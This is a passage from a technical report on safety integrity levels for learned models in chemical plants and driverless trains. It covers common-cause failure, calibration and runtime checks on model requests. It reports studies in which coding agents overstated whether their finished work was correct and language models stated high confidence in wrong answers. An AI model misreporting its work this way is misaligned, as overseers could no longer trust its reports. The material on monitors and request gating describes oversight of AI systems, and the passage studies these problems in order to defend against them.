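| 0.01 | None is low enough | None is low enough | None is low enough |

If c is 0.001 and the equipment is good, the model could miss more than one overpressure in eight. If c is 0.01, improving the model cannot help. A designer with money for either another thousand tests or a separate set of transmitters should usually buy the transmitters.

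### The factor-of-ten cap

In process plants, a simpler rule limits the credit for a model by capping the risk reduction a designer can claim for an ordinary control system. The first edition of IEC 61511 capped it at a factor of just under 10. According to Kenexis, the 2016 edition allows exactly 10, a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. To claim more, the designer must build the system to the safety standard.

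The model's PA of 0.05 is a risk reduction of 20, but a designer could claim at most 10 for a model in the ordinary control system. With the permitted 0.1, the reactor's PFD rises from 0.002 to 0.003 before counting equipment failures, which would still be acceptable with the more optimistic equipment figures. Even if thousands of tests showed that the model's PFD was 0.001, the designer could still claim only 0.1. The 29 failure-free tests that support a PFD of 0.1 at 95% confidence would therefore provide almost all the statistical evidence the plant could use.

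If the model reliably stopped nine overpressures in ten, the shutdown loop would face a tenth as many. Its limit would rise from 0.005 to 0.05, so it would need only SIL 1.

However, a protection gets no credit against a failure that also disables it. Marszal advises against crediting a control loop in any accident sequence that its own failure started. Suppose the model both controls the feed and requests shutdowns, and the feed control causes 0.09 of the reactor's 0.1 overpressures a year. The model could get credit only against the other 0.01. The safety loop's limit would rise from 0.005 to about 0.0055, which is still SIL 2.

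A separate model that only requests shutdowns could receive more credit, but IEC also limits how many protections may depend on one control system. The designer may count two protections that run through that system if something else caused the problem, such as a failed pump, but only one if the system itself caused it. On the reactor, the high-pressure alarm and the model's shutdown request might both run through the control system, so if the feed controller fails, the designer may count only one of them.

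Under Marszal's rule of thumb, two such protections may share the central processor but not sensors, input and output cards, or valves. In his calculations, two protections that share only the processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but not 1,000. A backup processor that takes over after a detected fault does not make them independent, because it shares parts and firmware with the main one and will not take over if the fault goes undetected. A model that sends its request to the existing shutdown valve would also break the rule of thumb, because it would share that valve with the existing protection.

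The cap is crude because it treats a carefully tested model the same as a few lines of quickly written control code. But it protects the plant against errors in the estimate of PA, which for a learned model depends on how well the simulator represents reality.

### Why assessors dispute c

Nobody can measure a small c directly. To show from operating experience that it is 0.001 or less, with 95% confidence, engineers would need 2,995 real overpressures in which no common cause defeated both channels. That would take almost 30,000 reactor-years. Simulation is little help because the simulator may contain the same mistake as the two channels. If engineers underestimated how fast the pressure can rise, they would set the trip point too high and train the model on overpressures that develop too slowly. Both channels would then pass every test in the simulator but could act too late in the real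 plant.

For hardware, engineers normally estimate the share of failures that affect both devices, known as β. A draft part of IEC 61508 (IEC, 1997) already included tables for estimating it. Suppose the reactor's channels have separate pressure transmitters, each still blocked on 9 overpressures in 1,000. If β is 10%, blockages add only 0.0009 to c, and the reactor's PFD is about 0.003 before other equipment failures. But Marszal warns that separate connections to the same process can plug at the same time for the same reason. If β is above about a third, the reactor misses its target again. Two competent engineers could easily disagree about whether β is 10% or 40% in a vessel that tends to form deposits.

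Shared mistakes in requirements are harder to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier was in control, but a fault prevented it from sending its commands. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. A flawed idea of what counted as a healthy computer had disabled both the control and the warning. The reactor would have a similar weakness if an "all normal" message from the model could silence the pressure alarm.

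Assessors therefore often refuse to accept a very small c, whatever the evidence. Littlewood and Rushby think that 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for a well-designed system, but they suggest 10⁻⁵, which is also the recommended limit for common-cause claims in Britain's civil nuclear industry. The larger number also has to allow for the fact that PA and PB may not be separate judgements. An assessor who sees channel A fail in a test may begin to doubt that the developers understood the requirements, and so trust channel B less as well. Multiplying PA by PB then gives too low a figure.

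Littlewood and Rushby admit that combining the two problems in one number may be too crude for systems that need extremely high reliability. They mention an alternative from Littlewood and Povyakalo, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the reactor's assessor is 95% confident that PA is below 0.05 and 95% confident that PB is below 0.02, they can be 90% confident that both channels fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The method works even if the two judgements are related, but it gives a confidence limit instead of the average PFD that the burst calculation needs.

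Burns and Littlewood are more optimistic about one type of failure, missed computing deadlines. They propose that the judgements about the two channels can be independent if engineers check one channel mainly by measurement and the other by mathematical analysis. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues still treat the dependence between an assessor's beliefs as an open problem in general.

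These refinements matter less for the reactor than for a nuclear plant or an airliner. Its c of 0.001 is already a hundred times higher than the nuclear limit, so the designer does not need to justify a tiny probability. The designer mainly needs to consider whether a deposit, a wrong assumption about the chemistry or a shared valve could defeat both channels more than a few times in 1,000 demands. A model that detects trouble from the temperature and the cooling flow would at least not depend on the same pressure readings as the trip.

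## What if only a learned model can recognise the hazard?

The reactor's shutdown compares a pressure reading with a limit. No such reading shows that a person is on a railway track, so a driverless train has to rely on a learned model for part of its protection. The most explicit published argument that such protection could reach SIL 3 comes from the University of Bremen. The argument depends on six image-recognition channels failing independently, which nobody has demonstrated.

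### Hazards that a simple sensor cannot recognise

A train driver watches for people, fallen trees and cars stuck on level crossings. An automatic system also has to tell whether an obstacle is on the train's own track or the next one, where braking would be unnecessary. Nobody can list what every obstacle looks like in every position and kind of light. In *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, a final report for the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß conclude that conventional automation is not sufficient for this task.

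Driverless metros, such as the one Paris has run since 1998, have avoided the problem for decades by keeping people off the track. But regional and freight railways have level crossings, open platforms and long stretches of line that anyone can walk onto.

### The Bremen design

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) proposes a driverless freight train whose safety system uses learned models only for recognition. A conventional program, the *kernel*, makes every braking decision. It calculates where the train can stop and chooses between the ordinary and emergency brakes. The existing signalling system still keeps trains apart. Engineers can therefore develop the kernel to SIL 4 under the established railway standards, and need a new kind of argument only for the recognition.

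The obstacle detector has three units, each with two channels. Each channel has its own camera, computer and power supply. One channel uses a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing or a differently trained network. If either channel reports an obstacle, so does the unit. The train makes an emergency stop if the three units disagree, and the kernel decides how to brake if all three report an obstacle. An obstacle therefore goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it.

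In the Bremen example, each channel misses 4% of obstacles, and an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day. If the channels fail independently, their miss probabilities multiply.

| Arrangement | Probability of a miss | Misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One unit (two channels) | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two units | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three units | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

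SIL 3 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ an hour). The failure rate would be twice this limit with two units and about 1/290 of it with three. Peleska and colleagues consider SIL 3 strict enough for freight trains because a collision would endanger fewer people than one involving a passenger train. They would keep a driver on board trains carrying dangerous goods.

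They also limit the train to 120 km/h, because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection at higher speeds. Even from 120 km/h, a train that decelerates at 0.5 m/s² needs about 1.1 km to stop, so the cameras would have to recognise a person from further away than that.

### When the equipment cannot simply stop

The low hazard rate depends on the train being able to make an emergency stop whenever the units disagree. But if each of the six channels reported a nonexistent obstacle once in 100 hours, the train could stop unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

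Peleska and colleagues suggest that better channels would later allow a majority vote, in which two of the three units decide. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, majority voting would raise the hazard rate to about 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, more than six times the SIL 3 limit. Each channel could miss no more than about 2.5% for the rate to return within that limit.

An aircraft in flight has no emergency stop, because it reaches a safe state only after landing. If its recognition units disagree, a computer or a pilot must choose which one to rely on and keep flying. A backup manoeuvre helps only if it avoids the hazard. The filter on the F-16 could turn the aircraft away from an altitude limit because engineers had programmed the limit into it, but nobody can program in the position of an unexpected obstacle in advance.

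The Bremen team hopes to apply its methods to obstacle detection for aircraft during taxiing, take-off and landing. Taxiing is the easiest of the three, because the aircraft can still brake to a stop.

### How the network would be tested

The 4% miss rate is an assumption. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) proposes replacing it with evidence from a statistical test that takes the network's internals into account.

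The testers first divide the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's answer changing on the way. The testers then draw random obstacle images until they have seen every known class at least once. This is the *coupon collector's problem*, named after a collector who buys packets until a set is complete. With ten equally common classes, it takes about 29 images on average, and it takes more if some classes are rare.

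The testers next suppose that the network has a blind spot, a kind of obstacle that belongs to none of the known classes, and assume how rare it is. They calculate how many more images they would have to draw to find it. If they draw that many without finding a blind spot, they can conclude that any blind spot is rarer than they assumed.

The classes help show that the test has exercised different parts of the network, but they do not make rare blind spots easier to find. If one obstacle in 1,000 falls into a blind spot, a tester still needs 2,995 random images for a 95% chance of including at least one such obstacle, as under the zero-failure rule.

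Peleska and colleagues tested their method for finding the classes on a network that reads handwritten digits, because there was no public collection of railway obstacle images. They cite reports that neither neural networks nor conventional image processing had achieved a miss rate below 2%. So 4% is plausible, but the test on digits has not confirmed it for a railway detector.

### Do the six channels fail independently?

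Gleirscher and colleagues propose checking that the two channels are independent by comparing the pixels each used to reach its answer. One channel might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. If a statistical test shows that the two sets of pixels are related, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

This is useful evidence that the channels work differently, but the hazard rate depends on whether they miss the same obstacles. A person in dark clothes at dusk may be hard to see by any method. Suppose one obstacle in ten is hard to see, and each channel misses 40% of the hard ones and none of the others. Each channel still misses 4% of obstacles overall, but the share that all six miss together is 0.1 × 0.4⁶, or about 0.0004. The hazard rate rises to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is 100,000 times the calculated figure and 340 times the SIL 3 limit.

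The cameras are exposed to the same weather and light, and they have almost the same viewpoint. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge fog, snow and sandstorms as a common cause of failure. They expect at least one channel to detect that its images have become blank or noisy, and the train would then stop. Low sun or light rain is harder to deal with, because the picture can still look normal while a distant person disappears from it.

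Networks trained on similar data can also share blind spots. If neither training set includes a person crouching beside a rail, giving the networks different numbers of layers will probably not help. If the same company labelled both sets, both contain its mistakes. Conventional image processing avoids shared training data but still depends on a camera. Littlewood and Rushby's result for two channels does not help here, because it requires one channel to be simple enough to be plausibly perfect.

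At two obstacles a day, the SIL 3 limit allows the system to miss only about 1.2 in a million, so the channels' blind spots can overlap very little. If one obstacle in 100,000 were invisible to all six channels, the hazard rate would be about eight times the limit. Testing the complete detector would avoid having to assume that the channels fail independently, but showing with 95% confidence that it meets the limit would take about 2.5 million obstacles without a miss.

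Under the railway standard EN 50129, redundancy counts as protection only against random hardware faults. Peleska and colleagues therefore use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, to account for the network's remaining errors. But UL 4600 sets no numerical targets for a SIL, so the Bremen calculation combines its method with a target from another framework. An assessor would have to accept that combination.

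### How reliable does obstacle detection need to be?

German researchers have proposed very different targets. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that earlier risk analyses of automated driving functions arrived at SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. The research project safe.trAIn considered a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. That is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and allows more than 8,000 times as many misses as a target of 1.2 in a million.

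Much of the difference could come from assumptions about how often a train meets a dangerous obstacle. The table applies the Bremen limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour to three possible frequencies.

| Dangerous obstacles | Highest allowed probability of a miss | Failure-free encounters, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two a day | 0.0000012 | 2.5 million |
| One in 1,000 hours | 0.0001 | 29,956 |
| One in 100,000 hours | 0.01 | 299 |

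The two targets would agree if a train met a dangerous obstacle about once in 100,000 hours, or eleven years of continuous running. Reliable data on obstacles could therefore change the required evidence more than a better network would. Thomas and Conrad expect that such data might justify lower targets, if the authorities and the public accept it.

Another way to set the target is to compare the system with human drivers. EU rules allow simplified approval for a system that resembles an accepted one, and a driver could count as the accepted system if the functions and interfaces are similar enough. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, published 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times and distances to obstacles, from experiments that varied the train's speed and the obstacle's size and colour contrast.

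Simply assuming that a human makes one error in 1,000 hours would set a demanding target. But Thomas and Conrad cite a study of accidents in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions, even in good visibility. A driver may see a person at once and still have too little distance to stop, so the other 70% is not the rate at which drivers fail to see obstacles. A fair comparison would give the driver and the model the same obstacles at the same distances, and count only the collisions that braking could have prevented.

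### What safe.trAIn argued and what it left open

The safe.trAIn project ran from January 2022 to March 2025 and worked on detecting people and large objects in front of a regional train. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the project's safety argument, which starts from a list of known weaknesses of AI, such as inaccurate labels and a lack of robustness. For each weakness, the engineers set goals for this train, turned them into requirements they could check, and collected evidence.

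*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies the method to the train's track detector, a model that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. It treats inaccurate labels, synthetic data and a lack of robustness as especially critical. The method shows where evidence is missing but does not calculate a failure rate. The engineers often had to set thresholds by expert judgement because they could not determine how much a given weakness affected the safety of the whole train.

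Zeller and Schnitzer report that suitable methods existed for many of the weaknesses. Engineers could, for example, check the labels, test robustness, and run the detector during normal service without letting it control the train. But the project could not show that performance on synthetic images would carry over to real ones. It also lacked sufficient methods for finding the rare situations in which the detector is unreliable, and for reliably recognising scenes during operation that differ from the detector's training data. It did not address how to control the remaining uncertainty in the model's outputs.

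The problem with synthetic images is probably the most serious for a SIL claim. According to Meller and colleagues, test runs on a working railway were difficult and limited, so the project planned to demonstrate safety in a simulated environment. A simulator could easily produce the 299 encounters needed for a 1% target, but passing them all doesn't support the claim if the detector recognises simulated people more easily than real ones.

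The project aimed to show how a safety case could work, not to produce a complete one. Meller and colleagues found no standards for developing an AI-based recognition system for trains and no rules for assessing one. The 1% is therefore a proposed target, and the project did not show that its detector met it.

### From one image to one encounter

A vehicle approaching an object takes many pictures of it, so missing the object in one picture need not be dangerous. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* calculates how much this helps an aircraft emergency braking system that recognises "no entry" signs at airports. The system can warn the crew or apply the brakes, but the calculation covers only the warning.

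The warning may fail in at most 2 of every 10,000 encounters with a sign. The network examines 12 images, and the software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. An encounter therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more images. If it misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of failure is the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of

C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

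Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 12 images the network misses. If the network misses one image in ten (p = 0.1), the sum is 0.00005, so it would fail in one encounter in 20,000. That is a quarter of the allowed 0.0002.

Successive images are not independent, as the paper acknowledges. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres a second, and the network must recognise the sign from no more than 85 metres away. Allowing 3 seconds for the pilot to react, plus the distance needed to brake, leaves only about 1.2 seconds to take all 12 images, so they show nearly the same scene. If mud covers part of the sign in the first image, it probably still does in the twelfth.

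Suppose the network misses some signs in every image taken of them, and its errors on the other signs are independent. In each row of the table, it still misses 10% of images overall.

| Signs missed in every image | Failures per encounter | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00005 | One quarter |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00015 | Three quarters |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00105 | 5 times |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 50 times |
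| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 500 times |

In the last row, the extra images don't help, so the failure rate per encounter equals the error rate per image. Milder correlation can also push the failure rate above the limit. If each group of three successive images always gave the same result, the 12 images would amount to only four looks, and the failure rate would be 0.0037, more than 18 times the limit.

The paper assumes independence only to set the requirements and says engineers must verify them with realistic sequences. That check matters because a network can meet the per-image requirement and still fail in far too many encounters. The paper calculates that 26,393 independent images would be enough to measure the per-image error rate closely. But if each image has to come from a different encounter to be independent, engineers might as well test whole encounters. About 15,000 encounters without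 a failure would support the target directly, at 95% confidence.

The same problem affects the train. At 120 km/h and ten images a second, it moves only 3.3 metres between images, so a person 500 metres away looks almost the same from one image to the next. Waiting for more images would give a better view but use up the distance available for braking.

### Protection that needs no learning

Although no simple sensor can replace the learned detector, engineers can reduce how much depends on it. Each measure below is a partial safety floor.

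| Measure | What it contributes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | A shorter stopping distance and a less violent collision | Longer journeys and fewer trains on the line |
| Fence | Fewer people and animals on the track | Construction and upkeep along the whole route, with gaps at level crossings |
| Light curtain | Detection of anything that breaks a beam at a fixed place, such as a train door | Equipment at every such place, and stops for luggage, snow or leaves |
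| Radar | Distance measurements in darkness and fog | Unnecessary braking for harmless metal objects, and weaker signals from people |

A speed limit is the easiest to introduce. With the same braking as before, a train at 40 km/h needs about 120 metres to stop instead of 1.1 km, so the detector can work at a much shorter range. But a 10 km journey takes 15 minutes instead of 5, and a train at 40 km/h can still kill a person it fails to detect.

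The German project AutomatedTrain combined several such limits. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain SystemComponents* describes driverless runs without passengers, at up to 40 km/h, between parking tracks and the stations where services start and end. The European Train Control System supervises the whole run, so the obstacle detector does not have to prevent collisions with other trains. Another project, RemODtrAIn, keeps a person in charge. According to Railways Africa's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection* (2025), it uses AI to support a remote operator in train depots.

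Fences help by reducing the number of demands. If a fence reduced dangerous obstacles from two a day to one in 1,000 hours, the acceptable probability of a miss would rise from 0.0000012 to 0.0001. The owner would then have to show that people do not climb the fence or enter at a crossing more often than assumed. Records from the line could support that claim better than a simulator could.

Radar is most valuable as a second channel, because it does not fail for the same reasons as a camera. Peleska and colleagues recommend combining the two and do not consider any single technology reliable enough by itself. Adding radar would probably increase independence more than adding a seventh camera, even if the radar missed more obstacles.

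Some recognition tasks allow a further check against a map. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) tests this for railway signals, whose positions the operator knows. If the model detects no signal where the map shows one, the train stops. Without the map or any other check on the model's detections, every simulated run was safe, but only because the model kept detecting nonexistent stop signals and the train made no useful progress. With the map, between 63% and 83% of runs were safe, depending on the rest of the controller. The map can reveal a signal that the model missed, but it cannot protect against every misreading or show where a person will step onto the track.

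### Certified products

Meller and colleagues reported that no product was available for fully automatic trains on open main lines. The AutomatedTrain project has since demonstrated the technology on a Siemens regional train. Railway International's *Siemens Mobility Achieves Milestone in AutomatedTrain Rail Project* reports that the train looks for obstacles throughout its journey and responds automatically. Global Railway Review describes this as groundwork for future approval. A successful demonstration is not a SIL certificate, and these projects do not show whether a manufacturer in another industry had obtained one for a learned model by late 2026.

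A buyer who sees "SIL 2" on an AI product should check whether the certificate covers the trained model or only the computer and conventional software around it.

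## How is a model's request checked before anything moves?

A conventional program should check each request from a model against facts that the model cannot change, such as its approved version, its permissions and the current pressure. The model's stated confidence cannot replace any of these checks.

### What "99% certain" means

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated model is 99% confident, it is wrong one time in 100. The reactor's shutdown must not fail on more than one demand in 200, and a model inside it must not miss more than about one in 625, so 99% confidence is not enough, even from a perfectly calibrated model.

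Calibration also describes groups of outputs, not single ones. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses between options and returns a probability for each, on short requests to a digital assistant. Of the 728 answers in Portuguese with a reported probability of 1.00, 724 were right. Jev rounds to two decimals, so 1.00 can mean 0.995, and the result is consistent with good calibration. But the error rate was 0.0055, slightly above the reactor's limit for the whole function, and the four wrong answers had the same reported probability as the 724 right ones.

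The figure is also an average over past data. Suppose a model reports 99% certainty for its output on every overpressure. It catches all the slow ones, which are 90% of the total, and misses one in ten of the fast ones. It is right 99% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. If a better feed controller then prevents the slow overpressures, the model will still report 99% certainty but will be right only 90% of the time.

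### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's outputs into ranges or sets of answers with a chosen error rate. Suppose a model predicts the highest pressure in the next ten minutes. An engineer takes 999 past cases that the model did not train on, records how far the real peak exceeded each prediction, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For an error rate of 0.5%, the engineer picks the 995th error, because 0.995 × (999 + 1) = 995. If that error is 0.4 bar, a prediction of 10.1 bar becomes an upper limit of 10.5 bar.

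On average, the real peak will stay within the limit in at least 99.5% of new cases. This holds however inaccurate the model is, because a less accurate model gets wider limits. But, as with the zero-failure rule, the old and new cases must come from the same mixture of conditions.

The 99.5% also applies to all cases together. A year has 52,560 ten-minute periods, so the guarantee allows the limit to fail in about 263 of them. The reactor has only one overpressure in ten years, so the limit could fail during every overpressure and still meet the guarantee.

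The engineer could avoid this by using only simulated overpressures. Conformal prediction needs at least 199 of them for an error rate of 0.5%, but it guarantees that rate only on average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. With 199 cases, there is a 37% chance that the limit from the engineer's sample has an error rate above 0.5%. To be 95% sure that it does not, the engineer needs 598 cases, the same number the zero-failure rule requires, so conformal prediction does not reduce the testing.

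Brom examined the related idea of letting a model act alone only when its confidence is above a threshold. A threshold chosen because past accuracy reached the target there often falls short of the target on other data. The shortfall occurred more often than allowed in 147 of 190 evaluations. A stricter method called Learn then Test, which accepts a threshold only with statistical evidence that it meets the target, passed all 190 but failed in two of six cases on newly collected data. When Brom set Jev's threshold on English requests, a guarantee of 95% accuracy held in only 8 of 51 other language versions.

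### How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy

Jev's makers trained it to return accurate probabilities. With general language models, researchers usually ask for a confidence figure in words.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. In one set, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and stated how likely the guess was to be correct to within a certain number of years. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents whether finished work on 100 programming tasks was correct. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six newer models on 41 questions about financial documents, with and without irrelevant files in the folder.

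| Study | Model and task | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 11 models, all questions | 88% | 79% |
| Michael and colleagues | 11 models, age at death within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Michael and colleagues | 11 models, age at death within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex, programming | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, programming | 77% | 22% |
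| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, programming | 61% | 27% |
| Sánchez | GPT-5.6-sol, irrelevant files present, answers stated at 90% or more | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Sánchez | Fable 5, relevant files only, answers stated at 90% or more | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Sánchez | Fable 5, irrelevant files present, answers stated at 90% or more | 93.5% | 88.9% |

The models were generally most overconfident on the hardest tasks. This is a problem for a plant, where a wrong answer matters most in an unusual emergency. Fable 5 was well calibrated on some tasks, but its calibration got worse when the relevant evidence was harder to find. Sánchez's automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong, so the real gaps between confidence and accuracy may be smaller.

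The most accurate models are not always the best calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The lowest average calibration error was about 7 percentage points, and five models had worse confidence scores than someone who guessed at random and always stated 25%. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that one model running on a user's own device stated about 99% confidence almost regardless of the question, so its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

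Asking the model again may not expose an error, since Okutomi (2026) found in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* that some confident errors may survive small disturbances. Kaddour and colleagues reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points by telling agents to look for bugs, but the instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence in good and bad work about equally. A second model is not an independent check. Sánchez found that models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions.

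These tests did not involve reactors, and later models may do better. But 200 correct answers in a row would show only, with 95% confidence, that a model is right at least 98.5% of the time. A model that is part of the reactor's shutdown would need to be right 99.84% of the time.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor outside the model can check whether the current inputs resemble the training data. The simplest kind checks each reading against its stored normal range. A better one also checks combinations, because a high feed rate and a low cooling flow may each be common but never have occurred together.

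*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, lists such monitors alongside checks on the sensors, on the age of the data and on whether the machine can physically carry out the command. None of these checks needs access to the model's internals. In one of its examples, an obstruction leaves only 0.8 metres of reliably clear space, so the evidence doesn't justify the requested movement. A low-level controller using out-of-date information might still accept the command.

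An engineer has to choose how unusual an input must be before the monitor flags it. If the monitor on the reactor checked the readings every second and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones, it would raise 864 false alarms a day. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the inputs it should flag.

Even an ideal monitor of this kind misses errors on familiar inputs. A transmitter stuck at 9 bar gives an ordinary reading, and the model may have learned the wrong response to a common situation. The monitor can therefore withdraw a model's authority, but the lack of an alarm does not show that a request is safe.

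### Estimating performance in the present situation

*CUBICS* makes a separate estimate for each situation, which can reveal weaknesses that an average hides. The paper tests these estimates on a network that detects people in images from cars. Over all conditions, the network found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or about 65%, but in fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22.

The estimate for r successes and s failures is (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2), which gives 0.25 for the foggy images. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate from being extreme when there is very little data. The test set contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the network missed it. The estimate for that situation is 0.33 instead of zero, with high uncertainty. A plant could use such records to remove a model's authority whenever the model has performed poorly in the current situation or has been tested on too few cases of it.

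The method assumes that the failure rate in each situation stays constant, so it counts old results as much as new ones, and the estimate responds slowly if performance declines. The method also counts a missed pedestrian right in front of the car the same as one far away. A single rate for each situation can hide poor performance on a difficult group within it, such as people in dark clothing at night. If the system mistakes fog for clear weather, the results go into the clear-weather record.

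*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* tests a faster response to bad results. In a driving simulator, a monitor checked a traffic cone detector's results in groups of ten images. An image counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. Violations reduced confidence in the safety argument immediately, and groups without violations restored it slowly.

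This asymmetry is sensible, but the monitor needs the true positions of the cones, which the simulator could supply. It also counts an image as a success if the detector misses four cones out of ten. On the reactor, a monitor could compare each pressure prediction with the real pressure a few minutes later. This would provide little evidence about missed shutdowns, because real overpressures are so rare. Since confidence falls only after a violation, the method cannot stop the first bad command.

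### A checking procedure

The following procedure combines requirements and research on functional safety, runtime protection and AI agents, but no standard prescribes it. A conventional program runs the checks, and the model supplies only the request.

| Check | What must be true on the reactor | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Engineers have listed which safety functions the action can affect, and the SIL of each | Refuse the request |
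| Evidence | The model version, recipe, equipment and present conditions match the approved evidence | Return the feed to the conventional controller |
| Role | The model has permission for this type of action | Refuse the request and alert an operator |
| Envelope | The resulting feed and pressure stay within the limits | Reduce the command or refuse it |
| Time | The request is recent and the plant has not changed since | Discard the request |
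| Log | The system can record the request, the readings and the result | Return the feed to the conventional controller |

Research prototypes already contain several of these checks. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a test for industrial language models, the model proposes an action and a separate program determines whether it is admissible. If it isn't, the program reports the first check it failed. *ADMITBench* is not a certified protection layer. Two versions of *OperAItor* also require a complete record of the evidence for each action, and check whether the operators' procedure allows the action and whether it can be reversed. An optional check simulates the next 30 minutes with and without the action. It rejects the action if the plant would cross a protective limit, and separately tests whether the safety margin would be worse than if nothing were done.

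If *OperAItor* does not accept an action within the permitted attempts, it sends no new command. This is not always safe, because the existing feed rate can become dangerous if the cooling fails. Engineers therefore need to define the fallback for each action in advance.

A strong result on one check must not make up for a failure on another. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) applies this rule to high-risk AI agents, so that a failed or unknown result on any mandatory check blocks the action, and high confidence does not waive a check. Averaging the checks into one score would let a model with excellent test results exceed its permissions.

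### Which checks need a SIL

If a safety function relies on a check, the check needs the same SIL as the function. On the reactor, a program that is the only thing stopping the model from changing the trip point would need SIL 2. It is usually cheaper and easier to verify a design with no connection that would let the model change it. A timer that ends an approved override would also need SIL 2, because the shutdown stays disabled if the timer fails.

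The same applies to checks on a shutdown request, if the plant counts that request as part of its protection. A program that wrongly refused one in 100 genuine requests would add about 0.01 to the PFD of the model's channel. If the ordinary trip provides all the required protection, these checks need no SIL.

Checks on feed commands do not need a safety integrity level (SIL) as long as the shutdown loop is independent and the designer does not claim that the checks reduce risk by more than a factor of ten. The log does not need one either, but a full disk must not delay a shutdown.

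### Shut the feed

Suppose the model requests a shutdown with a stated confidence of 60%. The shutdown affects the SIL 2 overpressure function only by making it act earlier. The model's role allows the request, and engineers have already analysed what happens when the feed valve closes while cooling and stirring continue. The program should accept the request if it is recent and really comes from the model.

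The low confidence is not a reason to refuse the request, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed overpressure. For the same reason, unfamiliar conditions do little to justify ignoring a warning, so the program could also skip the checks on the recipe and the model version.

The plant should still count false requests, because a stop can create a demand on a safety system. If the model makes too many false requests, a person should disconnect it until engineers find the cause.

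### Raise the feed by 2%

With the numbers used for the command filter, a feed of 60 kg a minute keeps the pressure steady. A command to increase the feed by 2% would raise it to 61.2 kg a minute, and the pressure would then climb by 0.0012 bar a second. The filter passes this command at 10.6 bar, where it allows up to 70 kg a minute, but reduces it at 10.79 bar, where the limit is 60.5 kg a minute.

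The program must check the resulting feed rate as well as the size of each step, because ten increases of 2% would raise the feed to 73 kg a minute. The request should also state the new rate, 61.2 kg a minute, instead of "2% more", so that a message that arrives twice does not increase the feed twice.

The time limit matters because the plant can change between the decision and the action. In an example from *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), an operator pauses a production line just before an earlier command arrives that would restart the conveyor. A gateway that checks only a copy of the plant's data can miss such a change. On the reactor, if requests expired after two seconds, the pressure could rise by only 0.1 bar before the command took effect, even in the fastest overpressure. The program discards requests that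 are too old, and the conventional controller takes over if the model stops sending valid ones.

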